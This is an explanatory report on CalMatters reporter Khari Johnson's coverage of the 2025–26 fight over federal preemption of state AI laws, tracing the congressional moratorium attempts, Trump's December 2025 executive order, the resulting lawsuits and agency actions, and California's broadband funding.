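# Khari Johnson's reporting on California and federal preemption of state AI laws

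## Johnson's coverage and the dispute over who may regulate AI

Khari Johnson covers technology for CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento that reports on California's state government. In 2025 he and his colleagues followed a dispute over whether the states or the federal government should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). State legislatures had passed far more AI laws than Congress had, and California had passed the most. That spring, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on July 1. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*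 (2026).

Johnson is CalMatters' first technology reporter. The newsroom's staff profile, *Khari Johnson*, dates his AI coverage to 2016, lists earlier jobs at VentureBeat and WIRED, and describes his aim as telling stories about people harmed by AI and demanding accountability. He held a fellowship at the University of Virginia in 2024–25, and the profile from its Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, also titled *Khari Johnson*, lists him at The Markup. The Markup, an investigative technology outlet, is now part of CalMatters, and the two sites often run the same article under different headlines.

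CalMatters covered the dispute at three turning points. In *Californians Would Lose AI Protections Under Bill Advancing in Congress*, Johnson (2025) reported on May 16 that a House committee had approved the moratorium. The Markup ran the same article as *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations*. On July 1, CalMatters (2025) reported the Senate vote that removed the moratorium. Ryan Tate, not Johnson, wrote that story, which San Jose Inside reprinted under Tate's name as *California AI Rules Safe after Senate Strips Moratorium from Budget Bill*. CalMatters published the third story, *Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*, on December 11, the day of the order. Its byline is unconfirmed, so this report credits it to CalMatters. Only the May story is certainly Johnson's, though he may have written others on the subject.

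These articles appear in multiple outlets. CalMatters works with more than 130 media partners in California and released the May story under a Creative Commons license that lets others copy it unchanged, for free, for noncommercial use. The public broadcasters KQED and LAist both ran it. The December story also appeared in The Markup as *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* and in LAist as *Why Trump’s new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*. The same figure in three outlets may therefore come from a single piece of reporting.

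### What the two sides want

Johnson's May story sets out most of the policy argument, though he quoted more than twice as many critics of the moratorium as supporters. The moratorium's sponsor, Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, wanted to end what he saw as a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte, a California Republican, made a fuller case at a committee hearing. He called the patchwork "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI" and said it would most hurt entrepreneurs who cannot afford to comply with different rules in every state. He also worried about rules that change completely every few years as political power shifts.

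Scott Brennen, a coauthor of a New York University report on state technology policy, told The Markup that states can try out different approaches, and that stopping them could make federal policy worse. He thought it would be better for the federal government to lead in some areas, such as consumer data protection, but complained that it wasn't doing so. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park who has written several of California's AI laws, similarly worried that overriding the state's efforts would leave regulation to a federal government that has been unable to act.

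So it matters a good deal whether Congress would replace the state rules. Its record gave Brennen and Becker some reason to doubt that it would. In 2024 members of Congress proposed 221 AI-related bills and passed four, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Someone who thinks most AI rules do more harm than good would consider a moratorium an improvement even if Congress passed nothing to replace the state rules.

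### Preemption, and what an executive order cannot do

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. For example, California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer the public free tools for detecting AI-generated content, with a fine of $5,000 for each violation. If Congress passed a valid statute barring states from enforcing rules about detecting or labeling such content, California's act would remain in the state's code. But if the state's attorney general sued a company under it, the company could cite the federal statute, and the judge would have to dismiss the case.

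The legal basis for federal preemption is the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties prevail over state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly by writing a statute that bars states from regulating a subject. Courts also find preemption without such a provision if a company could not obey both the federal and state laws, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose. Both kinds of preemption require a federal law that overrides the state law.

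An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, which does not include state legislatures, so it usually cannot displace state law on its own. A president can do more where Congress has given an agency authority over a field by statute, because the agency can sometimes issue regulations that displace state law in that field. But the president cannot give an agency that authority without a statute.

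Most commentators on the December 2025 order read it this way. KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025), a separate report by Rachael Myrow, attributes the expected legal challenges to Congress's sole power to override state laws. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, advised California employers to keep following the state's AI rules because the order itself preempts none of them. In the insurance trade press, IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* explains that a moratorium passed by Congress would have made preemption possible, whereas the order neither invalidates state laws nor gives the Justice Department new powers against them. Trump himself looked to Congress for a national standard. In the passage quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025), he justified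 action against the states as something to do "until such a national standard exists".

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, countered that Washington can set state AI laws aside under its power over interstate commerce, meaning trade that crosses state lines. In LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, John Bergmayer, legal director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, replied that states regulate interstate commerce all the time. He cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

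A simpler problem with Sacks' argument is that the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress. The argument therefore supports Congress's power to pass a preemption statute, which hardly anyone disputes, but not the president's power to preempt state laws without one. Without Congress, the administration can sue and ask a judge to find that a particular state law burdens interstate commerce so heavily, or discriminates so plainly against businesses from other states, that the Constitution forbids it. *Ross* makes such suits harder to win but doesn't rule them out. The judge would be applying the Constitution, however, so Trump's order wouldn't affect the decision.

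Congress' power is also limited. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who worked in the Justice Department under President Biden, told Johnson it was unclear whether a blanket moratorium on state regulation would be legal. One possible ground for doubt is *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies, and displace state law in doing so, but may not give orders to state legislatures. A moratorium that removed state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones could look like such an order. Its defenders could answer that it gives AI companies a right to operate free of state regulation, which is roughly how the Court explained airline deregulation in the same opinion. No court ruled on the 2025 moratorium because it never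 became law.

### How many AI laws the states have passed

All three CalMatters stories rely on Stanford's counts of state laws, and one story misstates a count. For the 2025 edition of the AI Index, the Stanford team searched the websites of all 50 legislatures for bills containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". They counted a bill only if it became law with the phrase still in it, and added laws from a tracker run by MultiState, a company that follows state legislation. They found one such law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. California passed 22 of the 2024 laws, ahead of Utah with 12 and Maryland with eight. From 2016 through 2024, California passed 42, and the next-highest states, Maryland, Virginia and Utah, passed 17 each.

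Johnson's May figures of more than 130 state laws in 2024, including 22 in California, match these, as does Myrow's figure of 42 for California over the decade. Tate wrote in the July story that 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. That cannot be right, since the totals for 2023 and 2024 alone add up to 180. The numbers on Stanford HAI's map of the states add up to 265 laws in 43 states from 2016 through 2024. Tate seems to have taken the number of states from the whole period and the number of laws from 2024 alone. The Markup and San Jose Inside both published the mistaken figure.

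In the July story, Tate wrote that the moratorium would have threatened 20 California AI laws "on the books", but Stanford counted about twice as many. Tate's number is probably a rounded version of the figure Johnson gave in May, which was more than 20 laws signed in the previous year.

The newest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), adds a record 150 state laws for 2025. California passed 20 of them, bringing its total to 62. Other organizations count fewer laws for the same years. MultiState published its own tally in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. KQED cited the National Conference of State Legislatures, and CalMatters, in its December story, used figures from the Transparency Coalition, which supports AI legislation.

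| Who counted | State AI laws in 2024 | State AI laws in 2025 | California in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | 20 |
| MultiState | 99 | 144 | not given |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | not given | about 100 | not given |
| Transparency Coalition | not given | more than 70 | about 12 |

The highest count for 2025 is about twice the lowest. Some of the gap may come from when each group stopped counting, but a lot must come from how each group defines an AI law. Stanford's definition is broad. The 2024 laws described in the 2025 edition include a Massachusetts act that funds government computer systems, with $25 million of its $1.26 billion going to AI, and a New York act that makes social media companies publish their terms of service. Few people would say that either act regulates AI. A keyword search also misses laws that govern AI under another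 name, such as "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that makes or helps to make decisions about people. Stanford's count is therefore better read as a count of laws that mention AI than as a count of "laws to regulate artificial intelligence", the phrase that KQED and CalMatters both use. California's first place looks more reliable than any of the totals, since the state leads in both Stanford's count and the Transparency Coalition's.

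Of the 144 state AI laws that MultiState counted in 2025, only 28 contained AI mandates for the private sector, which may be the most telling number for the argument over preemption. Most of those 28 were narrowly tailored to particular industries or uses. Another 67 laws restricted deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. A startup would therefore face far fewer than 150 new sets of rules in a year. But a company that sells nationwide may have to rebuild its product for even one demanding law in a state as large as California. Becker told Johnson that the state should be left alone because it is big enough to influence the whole country, though Obernolte could cite that influence as a reason for Congress to step in.

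## The attempts in Congress to suspend state AI laws in 2025

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to suspend state AI laws, first through the budget bill and then through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The House passed the first proposal, but the Senate rejected it 99–1. The second never came to a vote.

### What the House clause barred

Republican staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which Brett Guthrie chairs, published the moratorium on May 11, two days before the committee met. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The original wording appears in *House Commerce Committee floats 10 year moratorium on state level AI enforcement*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

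Before the full House voted, Republicans limited the clause to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. A committee spokesperson said they had consulted consumer protection groups and wanted states to be able to keep enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material.

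The version that passed the U.S. House of Representatives was section 43201 of *H.R. 1*. It would have barred states from enforcing AI laws until 2035, but not from passing them. It defined automated decision systems broadly, to include any computation based on statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. This definition seems to cover an ordinary credit score.

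Besides the exemption for criminal penalties, the House spared laws that help AI spread. To qualify, a state law had to meet three conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permits and procurement.
- It placed no substantive requirements on AI, except those that federal law imposes or that a general law applies equally to comparable systems without AI.
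- Any fee it charged was reasonable, based on costs and the same for comparable systems.

Supporters said the ban would not affect general laws, and Obernolte told a House hearing that states could still apply consumer protection laws that do not target AI. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support in the text for a general-law exemption. Weil seems to be right. To be exempt, a state law had to meet three conditions. Only the second mentions general laws, and a fraud statute would fail another because nobody passes one mainly to promote AI. Obernolte would have to argue that the ban itself doesn't cover such a statute, because a state doesn't "regulate" AI when it uses a fraud law against a chatbot company. A court might have agreed. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group,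 thought it reasonable to read the exceptions as sparing California's privacy law, but told Johnson that the state couldn't count on judges to do so.

### The votes in the House

Johnson reported that the committee approved the budget bill, including the moratorium, by 30–24. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's official record, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that members voted on the bill in four parts. The AI clause was in the communications part, which passed 29–24. The 30–24 vote Johnson cited was on the health part, which the committee took up last.

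The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215–214. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried to remove the moratorium, but the House Rules Committee defeated the attempt, so the full House never voted on the moratorium separately. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said on social media in early June that she hadn't known it contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). The bill was more than 1,000 pages long, but the moratorium was not a late addition.

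### The patchwork argument

In The Markup's version of Johnson's May story, critics responded to Guthrie's complaint about a patchwork of state rules and Obernolte's warnings about China and small companies. Some defended particular state laws, while others objected that Congress had nothing to replace them with. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, told the committee that a House task force had spent years identifying AI bills both parties could support, and that Congress had passed none of them. Meanwhile, she said, people had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and sexual deepfakes had harmed children. Utah had responded by protecting the private information of people who seek mental health care from chatbots, and New York by requiring chatbots to have a protocol for users who talk of harming themselves. Doris Matsui, a Democrat from the Sacramento area,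 agreed that Congress shouldn't stop the states' good work.

Ocasio-Cortez was slightly too hard on Congress. Within days of the hearing, Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires internet platforms to remove sexually explicit images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. But that law addresses only one harm, while the moratorium covered nearly all state regulation of AI.

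The May story includes more critics than supporters and gives the critics more space. Obernolte's case gets two paragraphs, and Guthrie and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who favored light regulation, get about a sentence each. Winters appears in six paragraphs. Both of The Markup's pull quotes come from critics. Brennen's concession about consumer data protection comes in the last paragraph.

Obernolte made a better argument at another hearing a week later. He said state legislatures had blocked a federal privacy law the year before because they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks". If states passed many AI laws, he expected them to defend those too, making it even harder for Congress to set a national standard. That argument treated the moratorium as a step toward federal rules, but the clause did not require Congress to write any. AI companies would have been free of most state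 regulation for ten years whether or not Congress acted, so they would have had less reason to support a federal law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the 2026 bill with Obernolte, said at the same hearing that people wanted Congress to rein in tech companies, not give them "blanket immunity".

Sean Heather of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointed out that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI separately. That is a good argument for a single set of rules, but the European Union has an AI Act, and the House was not proposing a similar law. The argument that the clause would help small companies is also weak, because it protected Google as much as any startup. Scott Kohler (2025), in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*, also doubted that the states were out of control, arguing that they had mostly restrained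 themselves because they wanted to attract AI companies.

### Whether the Byrd rule would stop it

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the use of prolonged debate to block a vote. Budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate, lets the majority party pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. Under the Byrd rule, each provision in the bill must change federal spending or revenue, and that change can't be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. A provision that changes neither can still qualify if it is a necessary condition of one that does. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser, judges whether a provision complies. If the presiding officer rules against a provision, its supporters need 60 votes to overturn the ruling.

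Gus Rossi of Omidyar Network, which funds public interest AI projects, told Johnson that the moratorium was very unlikely to pass the Senate because of this rule. Winters agreed, but he thought Republicans might tie the moratorium to a $500 million plan for AI in federal agencies and call the moratorium essential to that spending. The House had already put the two in the same section, which gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems. Weil thought the link was far too weak. In 2021 the parliamentarian had ruled out a minimum wage increase and legal status for some undocumented immigrants, both of which would have affected the budget much more directly than a ban on state AI laws.

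The parliamentarian never had to rule on the House version, because Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, replaced it on June 5. His text offered states a share of $500 million in new AI infrastructure funding if they suspended their AI laws for ten years. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for internet access. This made the moratorium a condition on a grant. The Congressional Budget Office also found that parts of the section had a small effect on the budget, which got it past the parliamentarian, according to Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025). The Senate also came up with the name "temporary pause."

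The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, approved the text on the weekend of June 21. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), from the law firm Covington, calls the decision a surprise. MacDonough then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money the condition covered. Cruz said it applied only to the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it could apply to the whole program.

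In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell argued that Cruz's text put at risk BEAD money the government had already assigned to the states. The states had not yet committed this money to the internet providers that would do the work, and they couldn't commit any of it until they certified that they had suspended their AI laws. The Commerce Department could also take back money it had already assigned and reissue it with the AI condition attached. Utah might lose $317 million even if it never asked for money from the new fund.

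On June 27 Senate Democrats announced MacDonough's second decision, that the moratorium could stay if its conditions applied only to the new $500 million (Axios, *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*, 2025). But in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock, two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text as covering all of the BEAD money, and this problem remained on the afternoon of June 30. They also found that private companies could probably use the moratorium to defeat state lawsuits. Because those companies take no part in the grant, their right to do so is hard to describe as a condition of it, and the parliamentarian had apparently not ruled on that point.

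Rossi and Winters were right that the moratorium would fail in the Senate but wrong about the cause. The Byrd rule did weaken it by turning a nationwide ban into an offer that states could refuse, at least on Cruz's reading. Winters came closer because he expected Republicans to get around the rule with a $500 million appropriation, though not the one they used.

### The Republican revolt and the 99–1 vote

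After the parliamentarian allowed the moratorium, opponents could still strike it by amendment, which took only a simple majority. With every Democrat in favor of removing it, they needed four Republicans.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most important Republican opponent in Congress. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without permission, with strong support from Nashville's country music industry. In May she told a Senate hearing that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace such protections. Her objection was similar to Ocasio-Cortez's, but Blackburn was willing to override the states once a federal law existed. Josh Hawley of Missouri said the problem was protecting ordinary people's rights, not a lack of AI development, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also opposed the moratorium.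 So did 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties.

On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted child safety laws and the ELVIS Act. Critics cited in the Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) said that states still couldn't enforce even exempted laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support on Monday night, June 30. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025), she called the language unacceptable to "those who need these protections the most". She and Cantwell then introduced an amendment to strike the whole moratorium.

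| Version | Length | States covered | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill | 10 years | All | Passed the House 215–214 |
| Senate committee text | 10 years | Those taking part of the $500 million (Cruz), or all in the BEAD program (Cantwell) | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise | 5 years | Those seeking the new federal money | Withdrawn by Cruz |

The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The outcome was less certain than the margin suggests. Cruz said the compromise would have passed easily with Blackburn's support. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said that only hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Besides Blackburn, the Republicans publicly against it included Hawley, Johnson and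 Susan Collins of Maine, who cosponsored the amendment to remove it. If no other Republican had joined them, Blackburn's vote would have been decisive, because an amendment fails on a tie. Once she left the deal, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to defend a text that was going to lose.

The Markup's July story needs two corrections. Ryan Tate wrote that the Senate had already reduced the moratorium to five years, but Cruz withdrew that compromise, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes the text that senators removed as a ten-year moratorium. Tate also listed Greene among the Republican dissenters in an account of the Senate vote, though she sat in the House. Her opposition still mattered because the House had to approve the Senate's changes and had passed the original bill by a single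 vote. By late June she had promised to vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium in it.

*Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, from Inside Privacy, another Covington publication, reports that the Senate passed the bill without a moratorium by 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House passed it 218–214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. Guthrie promised to keep working toward preemption.

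### The defense bill

Kohler wrote that week that another attempt would need either a new reconciliation bill or a compromise with Democrats. In November House Republican leaders tried instead to add a suspension to the NDAA, to which members often attach unrelated measures. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the NDAA, but the bill needs 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Republicans needed Democratic support.

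House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on November 17 that leaders were looking for support for preempting state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that he led the effort with David Sacks and that they hoped to head off new regulation in New York and California. Trump endorsed it the next day on social media, writing, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". The House and Senate had each already passed a version of the NDAA, the annual defense bill, without preemption. Chris MacKenzie, speaking for an advocacy group in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, complained that Scalise's side had published no text. Nobody outside the talks could tell which laws the provision would override or for how long.

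The opposition was much the same as in the summer. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). More than 200 state legislators, including six California Democrats, signed a letter against it, according to CalMatters. Several Republican members of Congress and governors also objected.

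On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were still looking for another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). This fits The Markup's December 11 statement that the second attempt "fell short last week". Negotiators released the final defense bill without a moratorium on Sunday, December 7, as StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) confirms. Early the next morning Trump announced he would sign an executive order on state AI laws that week.

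## The December 2025 executive order and what followed it

The executive order that Trump announced on December 8 built on two earlier documents. In July 2025, about three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. The plan allowed for "prudent" state laws but defined neither term. In November, while House Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, a draft executive order leaked. The draft kept the threat to funding and added lawsuits against the states.

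Trump signed the final version on December 11. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, found it virtually identical to the draft in substance but milder in tone. The draft had criticized two state laws by name: Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination and California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety protocols. The signed order criticizes only Colorado's. Bullock had thought the administration was virtually certain to target SB 53, but now considered it "merely probable".

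### What Trump ordered

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives three reasons for acting against state AI laws. It repeats the patchwork argument from the fight in Congress, and it claims that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

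At the signing, Trump compared the United States with China, its main competitor. "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi," he said, in remarks LAist published. Andreessen Horowitz, a Menlo Park venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, had urged Trump to restrict state regulation and celebrated the order. In September, according to Bullock, the firm had made a legal argument that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for large AI developers, burden the national market and are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

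The Markup's December 11 story paraphrases Trump and Andreessen Horowitz but directly quotes two opponents, a Democratic state senator and the president of an animation workers' union. It reports that the firm liked the order but doesn't explain why the firm thought the state laws were unlawful. The order directs only the Justice Department to sue, although the story says it requires the heads of three agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order gives other tasks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies.

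| Who had to act | Task | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department | Make states on the list ineligible for leftover BEAD money | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished in late June |
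| FTC | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Draft released July 1 |
| FCC | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline without the list |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption bill to Congress | None | Published March 20 |

*Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the agencies had missed all three March deadlines. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wrote that Commerce still had not published either of its documents. The delay held up much of the rest of the order, because the BEAD condition applies only to states on the Commerce list and the FCC's deadline runs from the day the list is published.

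### Lawsuits against the states

The Justice Department could already sue a state whose law it considered unconstitutional. The order assigned such lawsuits to a dedicated unit, the AI Litigation Task Force, and suggested arguing that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it.

The Supreme Court's pork decision, *Ross*, is the main obstacle to the first argument. Supporters of that argument therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a 1970 case about an Arizona requirement that growers pack their cantaloupes in the state. The Court said in *Pike* that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that some state AI proposals would fail this test because their safety benefits are doubtful. Bullock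 replied that weighing those benefits is the legislature's job, and that the *Pike* Court noted it was not reviewing a safety law. He thought the best-known state AI laws would probably survive, but a law that favored a state's own AI companies would not.

The second argument is hard to make because there are few federal AI regulations. Bullock added that if existing regulations did override a costly state law, the companies paying for it could sue without the government's help. As far as he knew in December 2025, none had challenged the most notable state AI laws.

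The Attorney General created the task force in a memo to all Justice Department employees, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Its first opportunity apparently came on April 9, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over the law that Trump's order had criticized. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case, arguing that Colorado had violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It said the law did so by making AI companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department used neither of the arguments that the order had suggested.

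*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the department's complaint doesn't mention effects on other states. The omission may mean its lawyers doubted the commerce argument, or simply that they preferred a different one for challenging a discrimination law. It is also unclear whether the task force was involved in the case. The department's announcement doesn't mention it, and the department didn't immediately answer when a reporter asked, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

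No court ruled on the Colorado law. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice on May 14, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has opposed each of the administration's moves, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have contributed to the replacement, but Polis had wanted to get rid of the old law long before. Bullock noted that Polis, a Democrat, had even supported federal preemption for that reason.

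In August the department backed xAI again, this time in the company's lawsuit to overturn Minnesota's ban on AI nudification technology, which turns ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views without joining the case.

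### Whether the exemptions limit the lawsuits

The Minnesota filing raises the question of which state laws the administration promised to leave alone. The order lists three kinds that should escape preemption: child safety protections, most rules on data centers and computing infrastructure, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. The Markup correctly described these as exemptions from the legislation Trump wanted, since they appear only in section 8, which tells his advisers what to leave out of their recommendation to Congress. The sections on lawsuits and grants contain no similar exemptions, so the task force may sue over a child safety law, and an agency may try to withhold a grant because of one.

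David Sacks gave a broader assurance at the signing, saying "Kid safety, we're going to protect," according to LAist. He was describing how the administration planned to use its discretion, and a state could not enforce that promise in court. Bullock also expected trouble with the category, because states could rewrite many of the laws the White House dislikes as child safety laws. Minnesota's ban, for example, protects children as well as adults, so whether the federal filing broke Sacks' promise depends on what counts as a child safety law.

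### The FCC and the FTC

Congress probably hasn't given the FCC the authority to override state AI laws. The agency's powers come from the Communications Act, which covers telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to apply the act this broadly "a Quixotic exercise in futility", in a paper that Bullock quotes. Courts have also become less receptive to new readings of old statutes since the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

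The FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, applies to AI companies. Trump told the FTC to explain when the act overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The argument seems to be that Colorado's law, which required developers to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, would force them to make an accurate output less accurate if it put some group at a disadvantage. Under this reasoning, the change would deceive the customer and break federal law. Since the company couldn't obey both laws, the federal one would override the state's.

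Bullock, who considered Colorado's original act a bad law, found two gaps in this reasoning. The act covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, so it could require a false output only if another valid law already did. And a false output does not deceive anyone if the company has told customers enough about how the system works. As far as he could tell, the FTC had never used the FTC Act to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

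On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) pointed out that Colorado had already repealed its law by then. The statement could still matter elsewhere, because other states also prohibit algorithmic discrimination. A policy statement generally can't override state law, but a company could cite it when asking a judge to do so. EPIC told the commission that it had no power to preempt state law at all.

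### California's broadband money

Bullock thought the threat to grants was the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. Section 5 makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment funds", the money left over after a state has paid internet providers to connect the homes and businesses on its list.

The Markup reported that California had "a potential $1.8 billion" at stake, much of it committed earlier that month to specific projects that would bring internet access to more than 300,000 people. That total matches the state's federal allocation of $1.86 billion, but the order's BEAD condition appears to apply only to money not meant for connecting homes and businesses. Under the state's plan at the time, that was about $288 million, or 15 percent of the allocation.

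The commitments were also less firm than the story implies. Broadband Breakfast's *California Announces Grant Winners With BEAD Final Proposal* (2025) described the early December awards as tentative. The California Public Utilities Commission, which runs the program in the state, didn't approve the plan until December 18, a week after Trump signed the order, and federal approval came seven months later. The 300,000 "people" were actually about 339,000 homes and businesses. The number of people who would get service was probably higher, since most homes have more than one resident.

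The plan then went through eight rounds of federal questions. The figures below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17920* (2026) and the state's total allocation.

| | Plan in December 2025 | Plan approved July 17, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locations | 338,564 | 269,322 |
| Money for connecting them | $1.576 billion | $1.415 billion |
| Left over | $288 million | $449 million |

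California therefore got approval for most of the money despite its AI laws. The commission attributes the $161 million cut to other causes: some locations already had service or no longer qualified for the program, and the state negotiated lower prices. Nearly all the dropped locations were due to get satellite service. The cut did, however, increase the amount the order could affect. The NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026), a summary from the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, presents the $449 million as savings for taxpayers.

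The fate of those savings is undecided. The agency postponed its March guidance on leftover money and on which states might be ineligible for it, saying it needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In September it announced that some of the $21 billion left over nationally would go to homes and businesses the first round had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that guidance on other uses would wait until the agency had a better idea of the cost of serving them. That could take until June 2027 if every step of the new round takes the full time allowed.

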